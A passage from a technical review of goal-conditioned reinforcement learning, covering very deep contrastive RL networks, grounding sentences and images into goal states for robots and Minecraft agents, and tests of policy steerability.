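The competing methods received only a reward of 1 for a win, although their designers had tested the subgoal methods with extra rewards for damaging the enemy. The comparison shows that Nimonkar and colleagues' method has an advantage when feedback is very scarce, but they don't claim it would beat well-engineered systems with richer rewards. People also supplied some knowledge of the game by choosing enemy health as the goal mapping.

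Several agents can also control a single robot, with one agent for each limb. On two simulated tasks, this setup trained faster than one policy for the whole body, and on one of them its final success was also higher. Each agent has fewer joints to control, which may make good behaviour easier to find.

### From 4 layers to 1,024

These experiments left open whether larger networks would help. Networks for this kind of task usually have two to five layers. One argument against using more layers is that a reward at the end of a long episode carries too little information to train many parameters. Contrastive RL gets more information from each episode, because every state the agent reaches can serve as the right answer to a classification question. In their 2025 study of very deep networks, Wang and colleagues kept the contrastive loss and changed the depth.

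They built each network from residual blocks. A block contains four dense layers, in which every output depends on every input. After each dense layer come layer normalisation and Swish, a smooth function that lets the network represent more than straight-line relationships. The block then adds its result to its input:

h_(i+1) = h_i + F_i(h_i).

Each block only has to learn a correction to its input, and useful information can pass through unchanged. The addition also gives training signals a short path back to the early layers. Depth is the number of dense layers, and each block has four, so a 64-layer network has 16 blocks. In most experiments, the policy and the critic's two encoders had the same depth. Removing layer normalisation or replacing Swish with a simpler function made deep networks perform considerably worse. The paper's list of settings includes the penalty that keeps InfoNCE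 scores comparable between actions, but its printed loss omits it.

The next table gives the average number of steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spent near the goal.

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| arm, easier pushing task | 308 | 762 | 2.5 |
| arm, harder pushing task | 171 | 410 | 2.4 |
| arm, moving an object between bins | 38 | 219 | 5.7 |
| four-legged robot, big maze | 61 | 441 | 7.3 |
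| four-legged robot, "hardest" maze | 215 | 387 | 1.8 |
| four-legged robot, U4 maze | 11 | 286 | 25 |
| four-legged robot, U5 maze | 1 | 61 | 63 |
| humanoid, open ground | 13 | 649 | 52 |
| humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3 | 159 | 50 |
| humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 | about 1,000 |

Wang and colleagues summarise the gains as 2 to 50 times. The largest ratios come from tasks that the shallow network hardly ever solved, so they are a poor measure of how well the deep one performs. In the big maze, the humanoid is near the goal only 6% of the time, even after a thousandfold improvement. Its result on open ground, where it spends 649 steps near the goal, is more impressive.

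On eight of the ten tasks, the deep networks also outperformed SAC, two methods that use hindsight replay, and two imitation methods. The exceptions were the two humanoid mazes, where SAC learned faster at first and the deep networks caught up but did not overtake it.

### The humanoid that went over the wall

Performance often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising steadily. For the four-legged robot in the big maze, the jump came at 8 layers. On open ground, a humanoid controlled by a 4-layer network fell over or threw itself at the target, while one controlled by a 16-layer network walked there upright.

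In the U-shaped maze, a wall stands between the humanoid and its goal. When its networks had 64 layers, the humanoid struggled to get round the wall and collapsed, but with 256 layers it got over. Sometimes it folded forward and propelled itself across, and sometimes it sat on the wall and wriggled to the other side. The goal specified only a position, so the humanoid could reach it by climbing over the wall or walking round it.

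Performance in this maze kept improving up to 1,024 layers, although only the critic's encoders were that deep. The policy had 512 layers because a 1,024-layer policy became unstable at the start of training.

Making networks wider also helped, but not as much. On three tasks, a network with 8 layers of 256 units did better than any of the 4-layer networks, including those with 2,048 units per layer. The paper states that the number of parameters grows linearly with width and quadratically with depth, but the reverse is true. The number of weights between two layers of equal width is the square of that width, so doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters, while doubling the depth roughly doubles it. In the paper's own examples, a network with 32 layers of 256 units has about 2 million parameters, and one with 4 layers of 2,048 units has about 35 million.

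### Better data or a better learner

A deep network might do better because it explores more and so collects better data, or because it learns more from the same data. To separate these explanations, Wang and colleagues trained three networks at once. One, the collector, acted in the environment and stored its experience. The other two, one deep and one shallow, learned only from that experience.

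With a deep collector, such as one with 32 layers, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one in all three environments. Both had the same data, so the deep network must have learned more from it. With a 4-layer collector, both learners did about equally badly. Extra capacity couldn't make up for experience the collector had never gathered. Online training seems to benefit from both effects, because a network that learns more explores farther, and the new data gives it more to learn from.

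In the U4 maze, the robot must first move away from the goal to get round a wall. A 4-layer critic gave high values to places close to the goal in a straight line, even on the wrong side of the wall. A 64-layer critic's values followed the route through the maze, which suggests that the deeper network had learned the maze's layout.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether an agent trained on short journeys can make longer ones. In a U-shaped maze, they trained the four-legged robot on starts and goals at most 3 units apart, then tested it on goals 4 to 6 units away. With a 4-layer network, the robot reached only the nearest goal. With 16 layers it had moderate success, and with 64 it sometimes reached the farthest goal.

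Wang and colleagues describe this as "some degree of stitching". The result is notable because the contrastive loss doesn't require the agent to join routes. However, an online agent can overshoot a nearby goal, and if relabelling used those longer trajectories, the agent also had some direct experience of longer routes.

### Where depth did not help

SAC and the two methods with hindsight replay gained nothing from more than 4 layers and sometimes got worse. All three rely on bootstrapping, which suggests that the contrastive loss matters as much as the residual blocks. Imitation with a goal input also improved with depth on one arm task, so contrastive learning isn't strictly necessary to benefit from deeper networks. Quasimetric RL did not improve with depth. Contrastive RL with a quasimetric network did, but it performed poorly in the U5 maze.

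On fixed data from *OGBench*, increasing depth from 4 to 64 layers sharply reduced contrastive RL's performance in two of three environments and improved it slightly in the third. Wang and colleagues tried deepening only the critic and changing how its last layers were initialized, but 4 layers often still performed best. Goal-conditioned imitation, however, improved with depth on one of the *OGBench* datasets.

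The lack of exploration can't fully explain the poor results on fixed data, because the deep learner in the three-network experiment did well without acting. But its data kept changing as the collector improved, whereas an *OGBench* dataset never changes. The paper doesn't test whether that difference matters.

Deeper networks also take longer to train. In the humanoid's U-shaped maze, training took about 3 hours with 4 layers, 17 with 64 and 134 with the 1,024-layer critic. Even so, on seven of the ten tasks the 64-layer agent overtook SAC's final score in less time than SAC's whole run. On open ground, however, the humanoid needed 6.4 hours to overtake a score that SAC had reached in half an hour. All of these results come from simulation with exact positions. A policy with hundreds of layers also takes longer to choose each action, which could be a problem on a real robot.

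### Getting the same result with fewer layers

Later papers have reused the setup, and several confirm that depth helps. They also suggest that ordinary deep networks use their layers inefficiently. *ANCRe* (2026) repeated four of the tasks with the same settings but let training change which layers the residual connections join. Its 16-layer network matched or outperformed an ordinary 64-layer one.

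*Three Steps at a Time* (Korniak, Dybek and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the original study, trains the critic on sequences of three actions instead of single actions. In the "hardest" maze, a 2-layer network with this change did about as well as a 16-layer network without it. With the humanoid, the change kept helping as the networks got deeper, up to the 16 layers tested.

*Arrive and Survive* (2026) adds one bit of feedback that marks when the agent has failed, for example by falling over. Its 8-layer networks did at least as well as the original method's 64-layer networks on every task in its depth comparison. Part of the benefit of depth for the humanoid may therefore have been learning not to fall, which a shallower network can learn from a simple failure signal. However, someone has to define failure. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues also built Survival RL on the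 original code.

These papers are useful checks, but they start from the original study's tasks, settings or code. An independent implementation in another simulator, or on a real robot, would be a stronger test.

### Giving the policy a direction

Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, left the depth alone and changed how the policy receives its goal. In standard contrastive RL, the policy gets the goal's coordinates. If a wall stands in between, those coordinates point straight through it. The critic's encodings can reflect the way round, because the critic learns from the routes the agent has taken, but the policy never receives them. Their method gives the policy the difference between two encodings:

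v = ψ(g) − ψ(q(s)),

where q is the goal mapping. The policy receives the length of v and its direction, together with the full state.

Early in training, the encoding of a distant goal is unreliable, so the agent aims for states it has already visited while gathering data. Every 25 steps, the agent draws 32 candidates from a pool of 512 recent states and picks the one whose encoding has the largest dot product with the final goal's. After training, the policy aims directly at the user's goal.

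The table gives final success rates in per cent for six of the nine tasks, averaged over five seeds.

| Task | Contrastive RL | Direction and waypoints | Direction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| four-legged robot, big maze | 18 | 30 | 28 |
| humanoid, U-shaped maze | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| four-legged robot, pushing a block aside | 46 | 43 | 20 |
| arm, easy pushing task | 4 | 55 | 74 |
| arm, hard pushing task | 29 | 48 | 69 |
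| four-legged robot, pushing a ball | 23 | 13 | 21 |

The full method averaged higher than contrastive RL on seven of the nine tasks. The gains in pushing are large, and a bigger policy network doesn't explain them. When Swaminathan and colleagues enlarged the standard policy to the same size, it succeeded only 5% of the time on the easy pushing task. In a separate maze test, reversing the direction given to trained policies cut their success from 46% to 0.2%, so the policies do rely on it.

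Other differences are less certain. The humanoid's 8% has a margin of error of nearly 10 points, and the humanoid spent an average of only 4 steps near the goal. The 64-layer networks of Wang and colleagues achieved 159 steps near the goal in a U-shaped maze, though training differed between the two studies. Swaminathan and colleagues suggest combining the direction input with very deep networks as a next step, but nobody has yet reported doing so.

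Aiming directly at the final goal worked better than using waypoints in the arm tasks, where the agent reached some goals early in training. The waypoints helped with the humanoid and the block, where the agent rarely reached a goal early on and most agents without waypoints failed to learn. The second result complicates Liu and colleagues' finding that one hard goal works better than a range of easier ones, but doesn't directly contradict it, because their agent kept the same goal throughout, while most tasks here use a new goal for each episode.

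Poor choices of waypoint may also be a cause. In a test with known shortest routes, 78% of the candidate sets contained a state on the way to the goal, but the program picked such a state only 13 to 19% of the time, compared with 8% for random choice. When states from successful attempts were added to the pool in the ball task, the program chose those states more often, but the robot didn't move the ball any better.

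## 2020 to 2026: turning a sentence or a picture into a goal state

The agents in those experiments received their goals as numbers, such as the coordinates of a target. Someone who wants a robot to put a cup on a shelf is more likely to say so or show it a picture. A program then has to work out which states count as success, which is called grounding. Since 2020 researchers have tried four main approaches: learning one goal space for both sentences and pictures, generating a goal from text, scoring states by how well they match the text, and using a vision-language model to choose intermediate goals.

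### What "put the cup on the shelf" leaves open

A sentence describes a set of acceptable states, but a goal-conditioned policy usually takes a single state as its goal. Any state with the cup on the shelf satisfies "Put the cup on the shelf." A photograph of the result also specifies many details the user doesn't care about.

| Feature | The sentence | A photograph |
|---|---|---|
| what the cup stands on | the shelf | the shelf |
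| place on the shelf | any | one exact place |
| direction of the handle | any | one direction |
| pose of the robot arm | any | the pose when someone took the picture |
| lighting | any | the light at that moment |
| other objects | not mentioned | one exact arrangement |

The user also expects things the sentence leaves out. The robot should let go of the cup, and it shouldn't sweep the plates off the shelf to make room.

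A policy that tries to match everything in the photograph may work on the wrong features. As with the puck in the 2018 work on imagined goals, matching the arm's pose can count for more than moving the cup. No action in the evening will reproduce the lighting of a photograph taken at noon. A goal mapping that keeps only the cup's coordinates would avoid both problems, but a robot with only a camera doesn't have those coordinates. "Close the drawer" would also need a different mapping.

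Reducing the set to one state also makes the task harder. The agent can satisfy a set of goals by reaching any state in it, so the set's first-arrival value is at least as high as that of any single member. Suppose an agent in cell 4 of the corridor must reach one of the last three cells. The nearest, cell 8, is four steps away, so at γ = 0.9 the value is 0.656. If the program turns the instruction into "reach cell 10", the value falls to 0.531. Randomness can make the difference much larger. If a robot drops a cup onto a shelf and it lands in one of 100 places with equal probability, the robot always satisfies "put the cup on the shelf" but matches the position in a given photograph only 1% of the time.

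Some instructions also depend on the starting state. "Move two cells to the right" means cell 6 for an agent in cell 4 and cell 9 for an agent in cell 7. The set of acceptable states is therefore a function G(ℓ, s₀) of the sentence ℓ and the starting state s₀, and we can't tell from a picture of the final state alone whether the agent obeyed.

### One goal space for sentences and pictures

Hindsight relabelling provides goal images without human labelling, but it doesn't provide sentences. In *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, Lynch and Sermanet (2020) added sentences to recordings of people playing with a simulated robot arm at a desk. They showed annotators short clips and asked what instruction would take the robot from the first frame to the last. The annotators labelled less than 1% of the data.

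One network encodes goal images and another encodes sentences, both into the same goal space. A single policy takes a vector from either encoder as its goal. Each training step uses one batch with image goals and one with sentences, and the policy learns to imitate the recorded actions in both. The policy learns most of its arm control from the image goals, which are plentiful, while the clips labelled with sentences train the sentence encoder to produce vectors the policy can use.

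The table gives success rates in per cent for policies that worked from camera images.

| Training data | Goal at test time | 18 single tasks | Chains of four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| labelled demonstrations | sentence | 20.0 | 7.1 |
| play, cut to the same size | sentence | 47.1 | 25.0 |
| all play | image | 66.4 | 53.0 |
| all play | sentence | 68.6 | 52.1 |
| all play, with a pretrained language model | sentence | 74.1 | 61.8 |

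Sentences worked as well as goal images, despite the small number of labels. Vision was a bigger obstacle than language. When the policy received exact object positions, its success with sentences rose from 68.6% to 88.5%. Four independent tasks at 68.6% would all succeed only 22% of the time. The scores for chains are higher than that, perhaps because the chains contain more of the easy tasks or because the score includes partial credit.

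The pretrained language model helped most with unfamiliar wording. On about 15,000 instructions that used synonyms absent from the training data, it raised success from 38% to 60%. But these instructions rephrased the same tasks, in one simulated room with a fixed set of objects.

*Goal Representations for Instruction Following* (Myers, He and colleagues, 2023) used a real robot arm and addressed instructions that depend on the starting state. Its system, GRIF, encodes the first and last pictures of a recording together and is trained with the InfoNCE loss to match that encoding to the encoding of the sentence. "Move the pan to the left" therefore corresponds to a change between two pictures.

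Both encoders start from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web. CLIP takes a single image, so Myers and colleagues duplicated the weights of its first layer and halved them to let it take two. They also filled half of each batch with consecutive recordings, which usually come from the same scene. Otherwise the network could match sentences to pictures using only the objects on the table, without learning what moved.

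GRIF was trained on 7,000 trajectories labelled with instructions and 47,000 without. On 15 new instructions, its success rates averaged 81%, compared with 45% for a method adapted from the earlier BC-Z system and 30% for Lynch and Sermanet's approach. A policy trained only on the labelled trajectories never succeeded.

On eight of those instructions, the full GRIF method averaged 74%. It averaged 48% without the unlabelled trajectories, mostly because the arm handled objects less well, and 8% without CLIP. The paper's main text describes the version without the starting image as failing almost completely, but the appendix gives it an average of 41%. Encoding the change therefore seems to help considerably, though less than the main text suggests.

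*Temporal Representation Alignment* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to instructions with several steps, such as "put all food items in the bowl". It added a loss that gives each state an encoding similar to those of the states that followed it. Suppose one recording shows a banana going into an empty bowl, and another shows sushi going into a bowl that already holds a banana. The bowl with only the banana appears in both, so training pulls the encodings of the two final states closer together. When the user asks for both foods in the bowl, the policy receives a vector similar to one it has already learned to follow from an empty bowl.

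The method, TRA, uses imitation with no critic or subgoals. It completed 89% of trials in which the robot had to repeat a similar task with several objects, compared with 30% for the best alternative. When one step had to come before another, such as opening a drawer before taking something out, it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 33%. GRIF, the same method without the new loss, never put corn, a banana and sushi in a bowl, while TRA did so in 80% of trials.

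Those scores are for goals given as sentences. With goal images, TRA's success in the drawer category fell from 60% to 43%. One possible reason is that a photograph also specifies where every object should be, but the paper doesn't test this. Results also vary between experiments. In the later comparison by Zheng and colleagues, TRA rarely succeeded with three objects.

TRA's theoretical guarantee is weak. For tasks twice as long as those in the training data, its bound allows an extra squared error of 0.25 per action dimension. Actions lie between 0 and 1, so a policy that ignores its observations and always outputs 0.5 would never have a squared error above 0.25. In simulation, TRA improved on plain imitation in most tests with short recordings. But on a single-cube task it succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 99% for an offline method that learns a value function.

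### Generating the goal from text

A shared goal space requires a policy that takes its vectors as input, but if a program can generate an image of the goal, an ordinary image-conditioned policy can follow it. Black, Nakamoto and colleagues (2023) took this approach with SuSIE, the system described in *Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models*. They started from InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits pictures according to written instructions, and trained it to predict how a scene would look a short time later.

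Given a camera image and the instruction "put the carrot on the plate", the model might produce a picture of the gripper closing on the carrot. A separate policy tries to reach the pictured state for a fixed number of steps. The model then generates a new picture from the current camera image.

This division lets the two networks train on different data. The policy trained on about 60,000 robot trajectories and needed no language labels. The image model trained on the 45,000 of those trajectories that had language labels, plus about 75,000 clips of people handling objects. The clips contain no robot actions, but they show what a scene looks like after someone has followed an instruction.

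The next table compares SuSIE's average success rates, in per cent, with those of a policy trained on the same robot data to follow text directly, RT-2-X, and a policy given a real photograph of the finished task. RT-2-X is a 55-billion-parameter model that turns images and sentences directly into actions, and its training data included more than 1.1 million robot trajectories.

| Scene | Text policy | RT-2-X | Real final photograph | SuSIE |
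|---|---|---|---|---|
| familiar table and objects | 63 | 43 | 83 | 87 |
| new background, moving a bell pepper | 20 | 0 | 5 | 50 |
| new table, some new objects | 18 | 75 | 78 | 88 |

The bell pepper was light, smooth and almost as wide as the gripper. The policy given the real photograph as its goal had no language to interpret, but it hardly ever picked the pepper up. SuSIE did better because its pictures showed intermediate steps, such as how to position the gripper. Its advantage therefore came partly from nearer goals, as in HIQL, and only partly from better grounding.

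The generated pictures sometimes contained background objects that didn't exist. The policy was fairly robust to these errors, probably because it attended mainly to the gripper and the target object. It had learned in training to ignore some of the incidental details in a goal picture. But the image model was trained on recordings, without information about what the policy could do, so it could generate a goal that the policy couldn't reach.

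A program can also generate a goal vector without drawing a picture. Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues did this in *A Generative Model for Text-to-Behavior in Minecraft* (2023) with STEVE-1, an agent that plays the game with a mouse and keyboard. They took a model that had learned to imitate 70,000 hours of play and trained it further on hindsight goals. Each goal was the encoding of a 16-frame clip, less than a second of play. They trained a second network to turn sentences into such encodings, using about 2,000 short clips labelled by people, along with instructions written by a language model and matched to clips automatically.

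At first the agent often ignored its goal and did what players usually do. Lifshitz and colleagues corrected this by exaggerating the effect of the goal on each action's score:

new score = (1 + λ) × score with the goal − λ × score without it.

Suppose the goal "get dirt" raises the score for digging from 1 to 1.5, while walking scores 2 with or without the goal. The agent still walks. With λ = 6, digging scores 4.5 and walking still scores 2, so the agent digs. With a suitable λ, the agent collected 7.5 times as much dirt and 15 times as much wood.

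Lifshitz and colleagues report that STEVE-1 reliably completed 12 of 13 early-game tasks. For two of the 13, building a tower and making planks, a person supplied a sequence of goals. STEVE-1 then built the tower half the time and made planks 70% of the time, but it almost never did either when given only the final goal.

The agent was too sensitive to the wording of instructions. It collected an average of 9 blocks when told "get dirt" and 27 when the prompt repeated the request in five different ways. Accidental details in visual goals also affected its behaviour. It sometimes gathered logs before building a tower, probably because the clip used to request the tower showed one made of logs.

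### Scoring states against the sentence

STEVE-1's clip encodings come from MineCLIP, a model that assigns similar vectors to video clips and the words that accompany them. *MineDojo* (2022), which introduced MineCLIP, used it to produce a reward rather than a goal, scoring how similar the agent's recent video is to the instruction. A user can then use any sentence as the instruction without collecting a picture of success, and MineDojo reports that these scores agree well with human judgement. *LIV* (2023) applies the same idea outside Minecraft, learning rewards from text or image goals and testing them on unseen videos of people and robots.

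A picture can score as a close match to an instruction without satisfying it. Web captions rarely distinguish a cup on a shelf from a cup just in front of it, so a model trained on them may not learn the difference. If the instruction is to put the cup on the shelf, and the cup on the shelf has a similarity of 0.30 while the cup in front of it has 0.31, a robot can get more reward by holding up the cup than by putting it down. Even rare errors matter, as they did in graph search, because training reinforces whatever leads to a high score and so steers the policy toward the errors.

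Even in the STEVE-1 tests, it was hard to distinguish digging from collecting dirt, or swimming from going underwater, using MineCLIP's measure. Lifshitz and colleagues also note that the original MineDojo agent, trained with MineCLIP rewards on 12 tasks, didn't generalise to others without more reinforcement learning.

The score is also less reliable for instructions that depend on the starting state. Judging "move the towel to the left" requires knowing where the towel was when the user gave the instruction, and a program that scores one picture at a time doesn't have that information. MineCLIP scores video clips, which contain some motion, but if the towel began moving several seconds ago, its old position is no longer in the clip.

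### Letting a vision-language model choose the next goal

Deciding which of two pictures is closer to success is easier than giving every picture an accurate score. Zakharov and Whiteson (2025), in *GoalLadder*, built a training method on such comparisons:

1. The agent acts for an episode, and the program samples five of its camera images.
2. A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, compares each image with the best goal found so far. The program stores any image that the model judges closer to the instruction.
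3. The model compares pairs of stored images, and the program updates their ratings.
4. Every 5,000 steps, the image with the highest rating becomes the agent's new goal.

As in the 2018 work on imagined goals, the agent's reward depends on the distance between an autoencoder's encodings of the current image and the goal. On the robot tasks, the method needs about 20 comparisons per 1,000 steps, compared with 1,000 evaluations for a method that scores every image.

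The ratings come from Elo, the system used in chess. A picture gains points when it wins a comparison, and gains more if the other picture had a higher rating. If the model picks the better of two pictures 80% of the time, their ratings settle about 240 points apart on the usual chess scale, so an occasional mistake rarely changes their order. (The paper prints the score for a win as −1, presumably a misprint, since that would lower the winner's rating.) More comparisons don't help if the model makes the same mistake every time, which is a concern because vision-language models are weak at spatial reasoning.

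Zakharov and Whiteson tested GoalLadder on two classic control problems and five simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer. It succeeded about 95% of the time on average, compared with 45% for the best other method that learned from text, and nearly matched an agent trained on the true reward. However, it trains a policy for one instruction, so a new instruction requires new training. It also assumes that a single picture can show the goal, so, as with the cup photograph, the goal includes accidental details.

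Other systems have a language model divide a long instruction into shorter ones for a lower-level policy. The chained goals in Minecraft show how much dividing a task can help, although a person chose the sequence in that case. If the subgoals are sentences, the lower-level policy still has to ground each one.

### Planning to a picture and acting in text

Some work on image goals also does without a trained goal-reaching policy. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a model on more than a million hours of video to predict the encodings of hidden parts of a clip. They then froze its encoder and trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, to predict the encoding of the next frame from earlier frames and the robot's actions. The second step used less than 62 hours of robot recordings, which included the actions but no instructions or rewards.

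A user supplies a picture of the goal, and the program uses the model's predictions to plan actions that should lead there, replanning as new camera images arrive. Assran and colleagues used this to pick up and place objects with robot arms in two laboratories, without collecting any data from those robots or training on the tasks. A survey, *World Models* (2026), argues that such models are valuable because they learn what is predictable and relevant instead of reconstructing every detail. This could make a goal picture less sensitive to lighting or texture. It is less likely to reduce sensitivity to the arm's pose, which is one of the most predictable things in the scene.

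In the robot experiments, Assran and colleagues also gave V-JEPA 2's planner goal images, including images of intermediate stages, rather than sentences. They did connect V-JEPA 2 to a language model, but to answer questions about videos. A generator like SuSIE's could in principle produce the goal images from text.

For software agents that work in text, the goal and the state can both be text. *Planning without Search* (2025) applies offline goal-conditioned reinforcement learning to large language models. If the state is a conversation about a refund, for example, a goal might be "the customer has accepted a replacement", and a critic could estimate how likely each possible reply is to lead there. The sentence doesn't have to be converted to a picture, but the training program still has to decide which conversations satisfy it. A customer who writes "That might work" could be accepting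 the replacement or politely refusing it.

### Following instructions without a goal state

The rival view is that goal states are an unnecessary middle step. A policy can take the instruction as input, learn from recordings of people carrying out instructions, and then improve in simulation using rewards for success. This avoids having to pick one picture to represent all the states that satisfy an instruction, and in principle the policy can also learn instructions about how to act.

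In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder argues for training robots first by large-scale imitation, then by reinforcement learning in simulation. His main argument is the history of language models, which became more reliable when developers added reinforcement learning to imitation. He also points to GPT-6 Astra, which he says can control robots on basic tasks without further training because its pretraining included first-person video and recordings of remotely operated robots. This is an opinion essay, and the analogy with language models is weaker evidence than a robot experiment would be.

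Given enough data, a policy can evidently learn the meaning of many instructions without producing a goal picture. The best measured evidence is RT-2-X's performance in the SuSIE comparison. It succeeded 75% of the time on the new table, and nearly all of its failures came from imprecise grasping or dropping objects, so it had identified the object the user meant. SuSIE still did better in all three scenes with far less robot data, but the comparison dates from 2023 and is weak evidence of how SuSIE would perform against current models.

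Supporters of goal states reply that recordings with both actions and instructions are scarce. Vedder himself describes robotics as "data poor". With hindsight relabelling, goal-conditioned training can also use recordings without instructions, including aimless play and failed attempts. GRIF's results show the benefit, since a direct text policy trained only on the labelled trajectories never succeeded.

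Goal-conditioned policies also need recorded actions, however, and save only the work of writing sentences to label the data. That work is shrinking. People labelled STEVE-1's 2,000 clips in a few hours, and three-quarters of SuSIE's robot trajectories already had labels. A direct policy can also learn during pretraining from video that has no recorded actions.

Computing the reward in simulation doesn't remove the need for grounding either. A simulator has the cup's exact coordinates, so a program can easily check whether the cup touches the shelf, but a person or a model still has to write that check for every instruction. If the check passes when the cup is balanced on the edge, the policy may learn to leave it there.

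The two approaches also overlap. TRA's policy takes a sentence at test time and never generates a goal image, but it learned from goal images during training. A goal state can therefore be useful as a training label even if no user supplies one.

### Measuring grounding

A robot's success rate doesn't show whether it failed because it misunderstood the instruction or because it dropped the cup. GRIF's retrieval test measures understanding separately. The model ranks 256 pairs of first and last pictures by how well they match an instruction, and succeeds if the correct pair is in the top five, which would happen 2% of the time by random guessing. GRIF scored 86% with 7,000 labelled trajectories and 52% with 1,000. But the incorrect pairs often show different objects, so a high score doesn't prove that the model can distinguish two similar arrangements of the same cups.

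Black and colleagues gave the policy a real photograph of the finished task, which tests control separately from language interpretation. The test works only if the same policy receives real and generated goal images that are similarly far from its current state. Otherwise, generated subgoals can outperform the real photograph, as they did in the bell pepper task.

Automatic scores can be circular. STEVE-1 pursues goals in MineCLIP's embedding space, and MineCLIP was also used to measure its success on some tasks. If MineCLIP's embeddings of swimming and diving are nearly the same, an agent that does the wrong one can still score well. Lifshitz and colleagues avoided this for a few tasks by counting the items collected or measuring how far the agent travelled.

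Human judges need rules too, and the rules partly define what the sentence means. In the GRIF tests, an object was "on" a towel if any part of it lay on top, and the robot failed if it moved any other object while trying to grasp the requested one. A stricter rule about position would have lowered the scores even if the robot had behaved the same way.

These tests cover new wordings, some new objects and short combinations of familiar tasks. They provide much less evidence about ambiguous or impossible instructions. If there are two cups on the table, the right response to "put the cup on the shelf" may be to ask which one. The systems described here would choose a goal or an action anyway, and half of their guesses would count as correct in the success rate.

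## 2022 to 2026: steering a trained policy, and what a goal state cannot say

Even when the user chooses the right goal state, the policy may not respond to the command, or it may reach the state in a way the user would have forbidden. Most experiments test only how well a policy responds to commands, a property called steerability.

### Four abilities to test

A policy can be steerable in one way and not in another. The table lists four abilities. For each, it gives a test and what a policy trained on one fixed reward would need instead.

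| Ability | Test | What a fixed-reward policy would need |
|---|---|---|
| accept a new goal | command goals that were absent from training | a new reward and new training |
| change goal midway | give a new command during an episode | a second policy to switch to |
| follow waypoints | give several goals in a row without resetting | a reward that covers the whole route |
| improve on a new goal | let the policy practise after deployment | a way to measure the new reward on site |

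A hand-written reward can include the command, so it doesn't rule out steering. In Bohlinger and Peters's test with a four-legged robot, PPO with such a reward followed commanded speeds more closely than the goal-reaching methods did. A policy is hard to steer when its reward describes a single task and nothing in its input can change that task.

### New goals: Pan

Pan is a network with 4 billion parameters that plays Minecraft. A user commands it with a picture of the desired result. Pantograph trained it as a first step towards robots that can act alone for hours, and describes the training in *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026).

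The company treats gameplay videos as trajectories without actions and uses hindsight relabelling to set later frames from the same video as goals. From this data, the network learns a value function, roughly the probability that the goal frame will appear later. It also learns to predict the next frame when a player is pursuing that goal. Pan then learns to control the game from a smaller dataset that includes actions.

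Players differ in skill, so a goal that is likely for one may be unlikely for another. Pantograph therefore has the value function infer the player's skill and habits from the video so far. A contrastive critic without this context would average over all players who had been in a similar situation.

A Pantograph founder who posts as Alex says the company trained Pan on about 500,000 hours of video, roughly seven times the 70,000 hours behind STEVE-1. Pantograph says Pan can fight monsters, search for particular objects, cross difficult platforming courses and build structures on command. The company says it didn't train Pan specifically on any of these goals. According to Alex, the team made its test environments after training the model.

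These are the company's own claims, based on tests it designed. If the team made the tests after training, they are fairer because they couldn't have influenced the model. But 500,000 hours of video must include many walls and floors, so a new goal picture can still show a familiar kind of task. Alex calls Pan "a lot less consistent" than conventional game AI, though capable of more diverse behaviour. Pan works only in Minecraft and doesn't yet take instructions in words.

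Winning a fight is also weak evidence of steerability, because players defend themselves whatever they had planned. A better test would start the agent from the same scene several times, with a different goal picture each time, and check whether its behaviour changed to match. This matters because an agent can ignore its goal and do what players usually do, as STEVE-1 often did at first.

### Changing goals midway: CARL

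If the user changes the goal halfway through an episode, a goal-conditioned policy acts as if a new episode had begun in the current state. It needs experience of similar states paired with similar goals, but not practice at changing goals. A policy that also receives its recent history may respond less cleanly, because that history reflects the old goal.

In *The Artificial Experimentalist*, Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues (2026) let people change the goal while an agent called CARL was acting. CARL works in Lenia, a simulated grid of cells that grow or fade depending on their neighbours. Some patterns in Lenia, called solitons, hold their shape and often glide across the grid. At each step, CARL can add or remove material in a small circle to turn a soliton in the commanded direction. Cvjetko and colleagues show that random changes can dissolve a soliton or make it spread over the whole grid.

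They trained CARL on 24 solitons, with directions from two opposite quarters of the circle, and tested it on 24 other solitons and on the remaining directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the commanded and actual directions, averaged over the episode. A perfect score is 1, and moving at right angles to the command scores 0.

| | Familiar directions | New directions |
|---|---|---|
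| familiar solitons | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| new solitons | 0.91 | 0.76 |

A constant error of about 24 degrees would score 0.91, and one of about 40 degrees, 0.76. New directions made a difference, but new solitons with familiar directions did not.

People also guided solitons through mazes by changing the direction in real time. CARL had no map of the mazes and had never trained with changing goals, but it redirected solitons several times in one episode without destroying their shape. Cvjetko and colleagues present the demonstration as a proof of concept. Some solitons fell apart or exploded when they hit a wall, and CARL generally couldn't repair a damaged one.

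Users can also adjust the penalty for each intervention, which varied between training episodes and which CARL received as an input. When a user lowers it, CARL intervenes more often and the soliton advances faster. Users can trade effort against speed only because the designers made this penalty part of the command before training. The designers also wrote CARL's reward, which combines direction with a separate penalty for changing the total amount of material, so the results are evidence about steering but not about learning without a designed reward.

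The maze also resembles a test of waypoints, although the commands are directions rather than positions. A person plans the route and the policy handles each stretch, much as graph search planned routes for a short-range policy in 2019. This works only if the policy ends each stretch in a state from which it can begin the next. The humanoid that lunged at its target and fell over would reach only its first waypoint. Even a policy that reaches each waypoint 90% of the time would complete ten in a row only 35% of the time.

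### Improving after deployment: Act2Goal

In *Act2Goal*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues tested whether a robot could practise an unfamiliar goal without a reward. Their system receives current camera images and a picture of the goal. A world model generates the frames in between, and a second network uses the model's internal features to select motor commands. The generated frames are closely spaced in time at first, to guide precise movements, and farther apart later, to keep the robot heading for the goal.

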